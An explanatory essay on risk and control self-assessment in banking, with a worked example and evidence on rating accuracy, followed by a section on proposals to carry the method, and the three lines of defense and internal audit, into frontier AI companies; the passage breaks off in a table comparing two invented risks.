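# Risk and control self-assessment in banking and in AI governance

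## How banks assess their own operational risks

A risk and control self-assessment (RCSA) is a periodic exercise in which a business unit rates its own risks and the controls on them. A control is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging, such as a second signature on a payment or a sprinkler in a server room. The staff who run a process do the rating because they know best where it goes wrong. Banks use RCSAs to manage operational risk. Proposals for governing AI companies also borrow from RCSAs, but most adopt the surrounding organizational structure without the exercise itself.

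Operational risk is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. This definition comes from *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the international capital rules written by the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors. It includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Another chapter, *Standardised approach*, sorts operational losses into seven types, with examples that include embezzlement, natural disasters and data-entry errors.

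A bank can often estimate how many borrowers will default by counting past defaults, but it can't estimate most operational risks this way. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Risk and Control Self Assessment*, a guide for practitioners, explains that accurate loss data are scarce and new risks keep emerging. Banks therefore ask the people closest to the work to assess these risks.

### The three lines of defense

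People can be too lenient when they assess their own work, so banks divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defense. The business manages its risks, a risk function challenges the business, and internal audit checks both.

The business unit fills in the risk and control self-assessment. Under the Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Operational risk* (2026), the unit should identify the risks in its own work, set up controls, assess their design and effectiveness, and report whatever risk remains. The risk function forms its own view of those risks and controls and challenges the unit's ratings. It should also be able to show evidence of the challenge, which makes it harder to sign off on the ratings without properly reviewing them. Internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether risk management works, audits the process, including whether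 the risk function is really independent of the business. In a large bank, that independence requires a separate reporting line, but a small bank may rely on separated duties and an independent review.

According to the Institute of Operational Risk, the risk function usually designs the RCSA, trains people to use it and may run the meetings, but the ratings belong to the managers of the unit. The Institute therefore advises risk staff that they may sometimes have to tolerate a slightly biased rating and flag it in reports to senior management. Presumably a manager whose rating someone else has overwritten will stop caring about it. The drawback is that a rating the risk function doubts can remain in the assessment.

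### From an oil company to the Basel rules

Control self-assessment began outside banking, at the oil company Gulf Canada. In 1987 its general auditor, Bruce McCuaig, was dissatisfied with standard audit techniques, which worked poorly for the company's oil and gas reserves. A consent decree also required the company to report on its internal controls. Gulf Canada had its operating staff meet to evaluate the controls themselves, voting anonymously so that they could be candid. The company dropped the meetings in 1997 but continued to assess itself by other means. By then many other companies had copied the idea.

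The Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* (2003) introduced international principles for banks. The Committee revised them in 2011 to incorporate lessons from the financial crisis. It revised them again in 2021, after a 2014 review found that banks were not adequately implementing several of them, according to *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the Committee's work.

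The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2011) describes risk and control self-assessment (RCSA) as an evaluation of inherent risk (the level of a risk before controls are counted), the effectiveness of the controls, and residual risk (the level after controls are counted). The current guidelines use the term "self-assessments" instead of RCSA, with the same contents. The Committee expects a bank to identify and assess its operational risks, and both texts list RCSA as one example of an accepted way to do so.

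For some years the ratings also affected a bank's required capital, the shareholders' money it must hold against unexpected losses. Under the Basel II rules, a bank could calculate its operational risk capital with an internal model if its supervisor approved. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* required four inputs to the model: the bank's own loss data, relevant external loss data, scenarios from experts, and factors describing the business environment and internal controls. RCSAs provided information for the last of these. The Committee wanted it included because loss records cover only the past, so they would not show the added risk if a bank had let an important control lapse the month before.

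Self-assessment seems to have had little effect on the capital figure. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* reports a 2008 survey of 42 banks that used these approaches. All but one ran risk and control self-assessments, and 76% used them directly or indirectly in quantifying risk. But only 14% let control factors of any kind directly change the total amount of capital. Most used these factors indirectly, for instance as background for the experts who wrote the scenarios. Two years earlier, the Committee had found that few banks could substantiate how they quantified the effect of these factors, and in 2008 it still saw difficulties with this.

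The Basel Committee proposed abolishing the models in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), on the grounds that they were too complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too widely to compare the results. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the decision and added that the old requirements had not covered some banks' losses during the crisis. The sources of those losses, including fines for misconduct, were hard to predict with internal models. The replacement took effect in the Basel rules in January 2023.

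The capital requirement for operational risk is set by a formula that does not use the bank's self-assessment. The formula multiplies a size component by a loss multiplier. The size component is 12% of the first €1 billion of an income-based indicator taken from the financial statements, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above. For a bank with an indicator of €35 billion, that makes 0.12 + 4.35 + 0.90 = €5.37 billion. The loss multiplier depends on how the size component compares with 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. It equals one when the two match, which for this bank means average losses of €358 million a year. Higher losses raise the requirement and lower losses reduce it. National supervisors may also set the multiplier at one for every bank, in which case past losses do not affect the requirement.

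Banks kept using RCSA as a management tool. It may still affect a capital figure indirectly, since *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that banks would reuse their old models for "Pillar 2", under which supervisors review each bank's capital needs individually. Losing most of the link to capital may even have improved the ratings. In explaining the 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee noted that banks have an incentive to minimize their measured risk when their own models set the requirement, and the same incentive would apply to any self-rating that fed such a model.

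### How a bank fills in one line of the register

The results of an RCSA usually go into a risk register, a table of identified risks with their ratings, owners and planned actions. The payments team of an invented bank might finish with this line:

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Process | Outgoing customer payments |
| Risk event | A payment goes to the wrong account |
| Causes | Mistyped account number; out-of-date payee record |
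| Inherent risk | Likelihood 4 (several times a year) × impact 3 (moderate loss) = 12 |
| Control | Dual authorization: a second employee checks and releases each payment |
| Control effectiveness | Design: adequate. Operation: adequate |
| Residual risk | Likelihood 2 (once every two to five years) × impact 3 = 6 |
| Risk appetite | Scores up to 8 |
| Decision | Accept |
| Owner and review | Head of payments; in twelve months, or when the payment system changes |

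Before rating any risks, the team has to decide the scope of the assessment. According to the Institute of Operational Risk, most organizations start from events that can happen, such as fraud, fire or a power failure, and rate each one. They can instead map the steps of an activity and ask what can fail at each. This ties the assessment more closely to daily work, but detailed maps take time and expertise, and the Institute recommends this approach to organizations that already have such maps. Because an organization can have hundreds or thousands of operational risks, some assess only broad categories, or only the risks that threaten a department's objectives.

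Next the team identifies the risks and their causes. Listing the causes makes gaps in the controls easy to see, because controls often act on one cause of a risk and miss another. For example, a second employee who checks for misdirected payments may well catch a mistyped account number, but will probably not catch an out-of-date payee record that both employees trust.

The team then rates likelihood and impact as if no controls existed. The scales usually have three to five points, and each point needs a definition so that different people use it the same way. In the Institute's three-point example, a high likelihood means more than once a year, and a high impact means a loss above 5% of cash flows. The invented bank uses five-point scales, and its team multiplies its two ratings, 4 and 3, to get a score of 12 out of a possible 25.

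This inherent rating is the least reliable number in the line. Hardly any bank has run payments without controls, so the team has to imagine what would happen, and the Institute concedes that such ratings are conceptual and easy to set too high or too low. They are still useful for sorting risks. A risk with a low inherent score may not need a full assessment, while managers can see from a high score how heavily they rely on the controls.

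Assessing a control's effectiveness requires separate judgments of its design and its operation. Dual authorization, for example, can catch a wrong account number only if the second employee sees the customer's original instruction as well as the colleague's typed entry. Even with that design, the control is failing in practice if approvals are logged two seconds apart all Friday afternoon, because nobody is really checking. Many banks have managers rate both design and operation on a short scale, but the Institute also describes objective tests, such as simulated attacks on computer systems or counts of policy breaches. It recommends rating the controls on a risk as a set as well as individually, partly because some risks turn out to have more controls than they need.

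Dual authorization lowers the likelihood from 4 to 2, so the residual risk score is 2 × 3 = 6. The impact stays at 3 because a second check does not reduce the loss from a payment that gets past it. A fast procedure for recalling payments would reduce the impact instead. Such scales rank risks without measuring the distance between them, so a halved score does not mean that the risk has halved.

The team compares the residual score of 6 with the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk that the board has decided to accept. Here the limit is 8, so the head of payments can accept the risk. If the two-second approvals had led the team to put the likelihood at 3, the residual score would be 9, above the limit, and the bank would have to act. It could strengthen the control, pass part of the loss to an insurer, or change the activity, for example by no longer taking payment instructions over the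 telephone. The register would need to include an end date for the work and a named owner senior enough to get it done.

Adding controls is not always the right response to a risk. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of spending £1 million to close a gap that threatens a loss of £100,000. It also warns that extra controls can create new risks. For example, staff who have to change their passwords too often start writing them down.

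Banks then repeat the cycle. In the 2008 survey, 43% of banks updated their RCSAs annually, and most of the others did so more often. About 12% reviewed them when something triggered a review. The Basel Committee expects the business to assess risks and controls whenever it introduces a new product, process or system, and the risk function to challenge the result. The Committee also describes a useful standard for the paperwork, which should be detailed enough for an independent reviewer to work out how the bank reached its ratings.

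### Workshops, questionnaires and the view from the top

The Institute of Operational Risk advises against letting one person complete an RCSA alone, because that person's bias would go directly into the register. The usual alternative is a workshop, for which the Institute recommends six to eight people and a maximum of twelve. Participants include the managers who own the risks and controls, specialists in areas such as information technology, and an independent observer who speaks up only when a rating seems too high or too low. A facilitator keeps the discussion moving. Sessions longer than two or three hours tire people and make the ratings worse, so a full assessment may take several days, covering inherent risk first, then controls and residual risk, and finally actions.

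Workshops are good at revealing problems that forms miss, such as poor communication between two teams. But they are expensive, and a senior manager in the room can silence everyone else. Some participants may also have an incentive to overstate or understate a risk, such as wanting a bigger budget.

Questionnaires cost less than workshops and reach far more people, which lowers the chance that a risk goes unmentioned, but nobody challenges an answer as the respondent writes it. Some people abandon long forms or answer them at random. Scales with a midpoint tempt people to tick the middle, so the Institute recommends an even number of options. It thinks questionnaires work best alongside a workshop, with people answering separately beforehand and then going through the findings at the meeting.

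An organization also has to decide who assesses its risks. In a top-down RCSA, senior managers rate the risks that threaten the organization's objectives. In a bottom-up one, departments rate the risks in their own work. Most organizations do both. Misdirected payments belong in the payments team's assessment and would rarely reach the executive committee. But if five departments each report that their second approvals have become a formality, the bank has a problem that no single department can see, and somebody has to read the five registers together to find it. They can be compared only if the templates use the same terms at every level.

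### Other tools, and the check against losses

In an RCSA, the payments team records its own judgment of the control, whereas in an audit someone from outside the unit pulls a sample of payments and tests whether a second employee checked them. Audit findings are evidence for the control ratings, and internal auditors can use the ratings to decide where to look. They should do so with some care, since a unit that underrates its risks would also be steering the auditors away from itself.

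Scenario analysis deals with rare and severe events. A group of experts and senior managers might ask what would happen if criminals with inside help redirected a whole day's payments, rather than going through the payments process line by line. The group works out the causes and the range of consequences. It draws on the RCSA for known weaknesses and may find others that the RCSA missed.

A key risk indicator is a quantity that a bank measures regularly to detect changes in a risk during the months between assessments. For example, the payments team could track the share of payments that the second employee sends back for correction. A fall to zero could mean that the first employees have stopped making mistakes, but it more likely means that the second employees have stopped checking. Banks often set thresholds for their indicators and act when one is crossed.

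Losses provide the most direct check on the ratings. The Basel Committee suggests that banks compare the frequency and severity of their internal losses with their self-assessments to see whether the process is working. The payments team estimated the residual likelihood of a misdirected payment at once every two to five years. If the bank's records show three in the past twelve months, the rating is almost certainly wrong, and dual authorization is far less effective than the team believed. High ratings with few recorded losses are harder to interpret, because the team may be too pessimistic or staff may not be reporting what goes wrong.

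A useful comparison of likelihood ratings with recorded events also needs a log that includes small losses and near misses. For capital purposes, the Basel Committee lets banks leave out events with a net loss below €20,000, and it counts money recovered from misdirected transfers as reducing the loss. A misdirected payment that was returned the next week would therefore not appear in that dataset, although the likelihood rating is meant to cover such events.

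Even a perfect log is not much help with rare events. An event that happens once in ten years on average will be absent from a ten-year log more than a third of the time, and a team that had rated it as a once-in-fifty-years event would then appear to have been right.

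## Proposals to bring the method into AI companies

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, have even less history than banks to check their ratings against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites limited historical experience as one reason it is so hard to work out what could go wrong with these systems. Several researchers have proposed borrowing from industries with more practice in managing risk, including banking. Most would have developers adopt the division of duties, the risk register or the internal auditors. Few proposals, if any, call for an RCSA by name.

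### Who would form the three lines

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, works out which people at an AI company would form each line. Schuett deliberately leaves aside how they should identify and assess risks. The proposal therefore takes the structure that surrounds RCSA in a bank but does not mention RCSA itself.

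| Line | Duty | At a research laboratory | At a large technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Identify, rate, reduce and report risks | Research leads, under an executive such as the chief scientific officer | Managers of individual AI products, under an executive such as the chief technology officer |
| Second | Advise and challenge the first line | A new risk team, or staff of other teams with added duties; legal and compliance | The existing risk team, with a wider remit; legal and compliance |
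| Third | Check the other two and report to the board | A new internal audit team, or at least one person with that task | AI specialists within the existing internal audit team |

The first line's duties, as Schuett describes them, come close to an RCSA. A research lead would look for risks in published lists and incident databases, then estimate their likelihood and impact, perhaps with the kind of matrix banks use. The estimates would draw on tests of the model for dangerous capabilities and on an assessment of the company's safeguards. The results would go to the board, typically in a risk register. But Schuett does not ask for separate ratings before and after controls, or for a fixed schedule for repeating them.

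Choosing a team for the second line could be difficult. Schuett leans against using an AI company's safety, ethics and policy teams, although they seem like obvious candidates, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Large technology companies have risk teams, but these focus mostly on lawsuits and reputation. Schuett would expand their remit to cover AI rather than set up a separate team, because having two teams makes it less clear who is responsible.

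Schuett gives three arguments for the arrangement. The first is that it would reveal risks nobody is managing. Two teams may each assume the other is dealing with a risk, or no one may be responsible for a diffuse risk. In response to the possible objection that such gaps are rare or minor, Schuett cites a public database of AI incidents, several of them moderate or severe, but admits that there are no public data on how many of them came from gaps in responsibility.

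Internal auditors could also find practices that look good on paper but don't work, which Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the model. A company might object that it already takes the most care when the stakes are highest, or that some of its staff already do something like auditing. Schuett would not rely on the first claim. The staff in the second have other main duties and are not independent of management.

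The last argument is that the board needs information that doesn't come from the executives it oversees. External auditors could provide some, but they may lack context, they see the company only at one point in time, and the company may not want to show them its most sensitive research. In other industries, internal auditors have sometimes stepped in too late or sided with management. Schuett attributes this mainly to the people involved and how companies set up internal audit.

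The arguments about weak practices and about the board both depend on internal audit, so a company that only names risk owners would gain little of either benefit. Schuett also concedes that the case for the three lines is theoretical, since no good study had shown that they reduce risk in other industries.

### Pairing each risk with a control

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) discuss the ratings in more detail in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Nearly all of them work at SaferAI, which also grades AI companies' risk management. They start from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. It serves the same purpose as a bank's risk appetite, but they think regulators should set it. The US aviation regulator, for example, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Since no regulator had set such a limit for AI,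 they want developers to set and document their own in the meantime.

The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators track the danger, and the most important is the model's capability, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. Key control indicators track how well the safeguards work, such as how many attempts to get around them succeed each month. The thresholds are paired, so if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching one. If it can't, the developer must pause development until the safeguards are good enough.

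A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the thresholds come from. Suppose a model with a certain hacking score would have a 20% chance per year of leading to a major cyberattack without safeguards, and the tolerance is 1%. The safeguards must then stop at least 95% of such attacks, because 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the next model raises the chance without safeguards to 50%, they must stop at least 98%, because 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01.

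Any two of the three quantities determine the third. A developer that accepts a 1% risk and has safeguards that stop 95% of attacks can't go beyond the first model. Campos and colleagues expect this situation to be usual, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks and the developer can mainly vary the model's capability.

In RCSA terms, the 20% is the inherent risk, the 95% is the effectiveness of the controls, and the remaining 1% is the residual risk, which just meets the limit. The payments team likewise compared a residual score of 6 with a limit of 8, but it multiplied points on a scale, whereas the AI developer would need actual probabilities.

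Those probabilities are hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. The developer must then reach a specified level of security against theft of the model to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Experts would have to estimate how a test score translates into a chance of damage, for instance through a Delphi survey, which collects their judgments over several rounds. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links remain difficult to establish. The pairing of test score and security level therefore still depends on expert judgment, but the experts must write down a number that others can dispute.

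The assessment of controls may be weaker still. Risk management standards require companies to consider whether controls work in operation, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the evidence on this for frontier AI as "severely limited". Campos and colleagues would accept graded security levels where no continuous measure of protection against theft exists. If a model has become dangerous in itself, they want positive evidence that it will not cause harm, but they note that in early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that gives strong assurance of this for large language models.

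Most of the work would happen before the final training run. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and managers are under less pressure to compromise when no release date is near. Developers can also roughly predict a model's capabilities from the computing power they plan to use, and prepare matching safeguards. They would still have to measure both indicators during training and after release.

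The proposal also includes a risk register, which is the part most like an RCSA. Each entry names the risk owner and gives the inherent and residual risk of the company's riskiest model, the indicators, the state of the safeguards and an action plan. The payments team's line has nearly the same fields. But Campos and colleagues don't use the name RCSA or say that the staff closest to the work should do the rating. Their risk owners are senior managers, and a separate chief risk officer advises and challenges them.

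### Internal audit and the European code

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues specifically for the third line, internal audit. Dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone noticing, and developers did not seem to Schuett to follow best practice in governing risk. But auditors add friction, senior managers can capture them, and their value depends on recognizing practices that don't work.

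*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design choices involved. Auditors could examine the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behavior. They could also examine the systems around it, such as access controls and incident response, or the company's governance, such as who can stop a release. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and its findings go out of date fastest, because models change and people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost less and stay valid for longer, but a company with a dangerous model could still pass one.

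Major AI models come out too often for the usual annual cycle. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about one every 110 days. A company that released models at that rate and audited one a year would leave most of them unexamined. Gomez and colleagues recommend different frequencies for different subjects, from annual reviews to continuous auditing.

They also favor a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company works with outside specialists. This makes it easier to give different people different levels of access. Auditors do a better audit when they see more of the company's code, logs and test results, but each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

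Internal audit does not replace a self-assessment, because auditors need something to audit. Gomez and colleagues want the audit plan to follow from the company's risk profile, which a bank's auditors can draw partly from its RCSAs. At an AI developer without RCSAs, the auditors would presumably have to list the risks themselves, which would make them less independent when they later checked whether the list was complete.

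The European Union has made part of this method a formal commitment in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, Commitment 8 requires each signatory to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how it manages systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The assessment covers how the company identifies, prioritizes, reduces and monitors these risks, and the results go to the board or an equivalent body.

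This assurance is close to the work of a bank's third line, but the Code gives signatories more freedom to choose how to organize it and whether to bring in outsiders. Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for the process but does not specify how to rate a risk, so a company could meet it without anything like an RCSA.

In February 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, listed a minimum set of governance components and asked AI companies to assess themselves against it. Companies doing this check whether they have the right structure, whereas in an RCSA they would rate particular risks and controls. A company could therefore have every component on the list and still rate its risks badly.

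### What the companies have committed to

SaferAI made a similar comparison from the outside in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks are developers' published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Signatories of the EU Code must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and under a California law, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

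The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from the framework by Campos and colleagues. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. SaferAI wrote both the standard and the grades, and some of the same people worked on both, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's own approach.

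An imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerances and paired indicators. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. This suggests that AI companies could adopt the banks' division of duties, because most of its elements already exist at one company or another, but that none has yet made the numerical part work. No single company has combined those elements, however, and the highest governance score was Anthropic's, at 49%.

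Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitment to internal audit. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. It was unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check whether staff had followed procedure. Anthropic commits to a roughly annual review by an outside party but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", whereas a bank's auditors would also want to know whether the controls work.

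The scores reflect what the companies have written down, and actual practice may be better or worse. Meta's zero, for instance, does not mean the company has no internal auditors. Schuett found in 2023 that the large technology companies all seemed to have them, though they often neglected the risks of AI to society.

The frameworks contain parts of the first and second lines. Microsoft assigns risks to designated senior executives. Nvidia describes a repository of hazards, which sounds much like a risk register. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and releasing models and oversees how the company carries out its policy. The researchers could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second.

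OpenAI's process is closest to the sequence of ratings in an RCSA. Staff compile test results into one report on what the model can do and write another on the planned safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group then reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. This corresponds roughly to rating the inherent risk, the controls and the residual risk, with a second group to challenge the result. But the leaders can also decide without the group, which removes the challenge that the Basel Committee expects in a bank.

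Companies keep revising these documents. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. By June 2026 OpenAI had a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its older Preparedness Framework. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares both with Anthropic's policy. In Samadi's account, a concern about what a model can do passes through thresholds, tests, safeguard design and internal review before the company discloses part of the result. A bank's risk register usually stays inside the bank, where supervisors can ask to see it.

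### Banks that use AI themselves

Bank supervisors have had to decide where AI fits into the existing method. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of quantitative models, such as those banks use for credit scoring. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that covers these systems under the name "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Under the framework, AI can add to existing categories of risk, such as operational and credit risk, and banks should manage it within those categories. Examiners should not treat it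 as a separate category. The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework for self-assessment, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

If the invented bank replaced the second employee who checks payments with an AI agent, a payment to the wrong account would still be an operational risk on the same line of the register, but the team would have to rate the control again. The OCC suggests classifying a use of AI by its possible consequences, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may assess each use before deployment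 and after any material change, which is in line with the Basel guidelines on new systems.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), described good practice at selected banks in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), including how they kept inventories of their AI and assessed how much each use mattered. In October 2026 it issued guidelines that set formal expectations for all financial institutions and take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations, including clear accountability and the assessment of AI risks from development through use. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI. RCSA is neither among the key expectations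 on Xinhua's list nor one of the sixteen components of the OCC's framework.

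## How accurate self-assessments have been

The case for letting a business unit rate its own risks depends on three premises: the people closest to a process know its risks best, they report what they know, and the rating scale preserves what they report. Banks usually keep their risk registers private, so outsiders can rarely compare RCSA ratings with later events. Most of the available evidence comes from bank scandals, surveys, and companies' assessments of their own financial controls. It supports the first premise fairly well and the other two much less.

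### What people close to the work know

Employees who handle transactions every day know the workflow and its weak points. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) argues that this knowledge helps employees design detailed controls and notice early when one is failing. Internal auditors visit only periodically and can't monitor a process as closely.

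In 2018 a panel examined the Commonwealth Bank of Australia after incidents that included breaches of money-laundering rules and mis-sold credit card insurance. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), concluded that the bank's operational risk framework "worked better on paper than in practice". The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) then asked 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the panel's findings.

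APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) reported that almost all the institutions it covered admitted to shortcomings, but few discovered anything new. They said their boards and senior managers already knew about most of the weaknesses. Some problems had lasted for years, which the institutions typically blamed on competing priorities and tight budgets. Boards have some reason to claim they already knew about a problem, but if these claims are even roughly true, the institutions did not lack knowledge of their weaknesses.

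APRA found that the institutions' self-assessments generally described symptoms without explaining their causes. Institutions were also noticeably gentler on their boards and senior leaders. Many described a strong board and a good "tone from the top" while admitting weaknesses in most or all of the areas the panel had covered. A small number treated the self-assessment as a box-ticking exercise.

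These were broad assessments of governance and culture, not RCSAs. A payments team that has to say whether a second employee really checks each payment faces a much narrower question, and its answer would probably be more accurate.

### Whether they report it

At Wells Fargo, a large US bank, good ratings coexisted with a problem that thousands of people knew about. Employees under pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, according to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). Some also moved customers' money without consent or falsified their personal details. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such violations, but Wells Fargo's *Board Report* says the board learned this number only from settlements with the authorities in September 2016.

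In the meantime, internal audit rated the risk control culture of the Community Bank, the division responsible, "strong" in 2013 and 2014 and "satisfactory" in March 2016, according to Shared Assessments, which cites the board's investigation. BankersOnline's *Former Wells Fargo risk officer pays $1.25M CMP* reports that Wells Fargo's chief risk officer co-wrote yearly memoranda from 2014 to 2016 that rated the division's management of sales practices "satisfactory". These ratings came from the second and third lines, whose job was to catch an overly favorable view in the first, and were not RCSAs.

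The OCC also found that the division's risk officer had failed to pass on known or obvious risks and given examiners misleading information. It imposed a $10 million penalty but settled for $0 shortly before a federal court was due to hear the officer's appeal, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Banking Dive reports that the OCC kept a restriction on the officer's work and maintained that its actions were warranted. The settlement leaves some doubt about how much the officer was to blame, though not about whether the misconduct happened.

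The bank may also have failed to assess the risks of its goal of selling eight products to each household, in which case even completely honest ratings would not have revealed them. In 2010 OCC examiners wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks and controls around this goal. The OCC's *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* quotes their note and criticizes them for not acting on it.

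After reading the Australian self-assessments, APRA considered making institutions with serious problems hold extra capital until they had fixed those problems. This is a sensible way to speed up repairs, but it gives institutions that expect it a reason to describe their problems more mildly next time.

### Companies with and without an auditor

US company law offers better evidence than a single scandal of how often managers rate their own controls too highly, because it requires outside audits of those controls at only some companies. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on them. Congress later exempted certain smaller and newer companies from section 404(b). The US Government Accountability Office found that the law's costs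 were proportionally heavier for small companies.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the savings and costs of the exemption. To estimate the savings, they compared the rise in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, according to a summary on freewritings.law (2018). Exempt companies saved $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014, but some misreported the state of their controls. Those companies did not fix the weaknesses, which lowered their operating performance by $719 million, nearly twice the savings. Their market value also fell by $935 million, later than it would have if they had disclosed the problems. This fall is harder to count as a cost to society, since investors who sold before the bad news gained what the buyers lost.

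A later study, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, points the other way. It examines an amendment that extended the exemption to more companies with low revenue. The researchers compared companies under the revenue threshold with companies just over it, before and after the change, and found no evidence that the newly exempt companies' controls or financial reports got worse. These companies also rarely paid for a voluntary audit of their controls, which suggests that they did not think it was worth the money.

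The two results can be partly reconciled. McCallen and colleagues measured the quality of controls partly by the number of reported material weaknesses, meaning flaws serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. If companies without an auditor report fewer of their weaknesses, that number would not rise even if their controls deteriorated. But the researchers also found no increase in misstatements in the accounts, which is harder to explain this way. An outside check probably catches some misreporting, but for the smallest companies it may still cost more than it is worth.

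Auditors also miss a lot. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* describes a study of 14,000 auditor opinions on the controls of large and midsized companies. Auditors had reported a material weakness before almost 30% of the frauds that later came to light, but not before the rest.

### What banks reported about their own RCSAs

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014) is the closest thing to a broad survey of RCSA in practice. It covered 60 systemically important banks (those whose failure could damage the wider financial system) in 20 jurisdictions. The review was itself a self-assessment. Each bank rated itself on 180 questions, from 1 (not implemented) to 4 (fully complied with), and no supervisor visited the banks to check the answers.

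Most of the banks had some form of RCSA, but fewer than half used it across the whole organization. Some left out inherent risk, controls or residual risk, the three basic parts of an RCSA. Many applied it only to business units and exempted risk management, compliance and internal audit. Few reviewed their riskier businesses more often than the safer ones. About two thirds had fully implemented risk and control assessments for new products and initiatives, where banks have the least experience.

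The banks had little reason to make themselves look worse, so these gaps are probably real and may be larger than reported. The favorable answers are more doubtful. Most banks claimed to comply fully with the three lines of defense, but their written comments to the Basel Committee indicated otherwise. A few had given the second line duties that belonged to the business. Some (in the review, this usually means between 10 and 20 banks) had significant difficulty consistently challenging the first line's assessments or showing evidence that they had done so.

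That discrepancy was visible only because the questionnaire collected comments as well as ratings. A supervisor who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the three lines of defence were working well at most of these banks.

### What the rating scale loses

A team that knows its risks and reports them honestly can still produce a misleading risk register. The points on a rating scale show only rank, so multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order.

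Suppose the invented bank's impact scale rises roughly tenfold with each point, so that a 2 means a loss of €10,000 to €100,000 and a 5 means more than €10 million. Its likelihood scale runs from 1 (less than once in five years) to 5. Two of its risks might look like this:

| Risk (invented) | Likelihood × impact | Score | What the team expects | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-machine faults | 4 × 2 | 8 | Six a year, at €20,000 each | €120,000 |
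| Fire in the data center | 1 × 5 | 5 | One in twenty years, at €40 million | €2 million |

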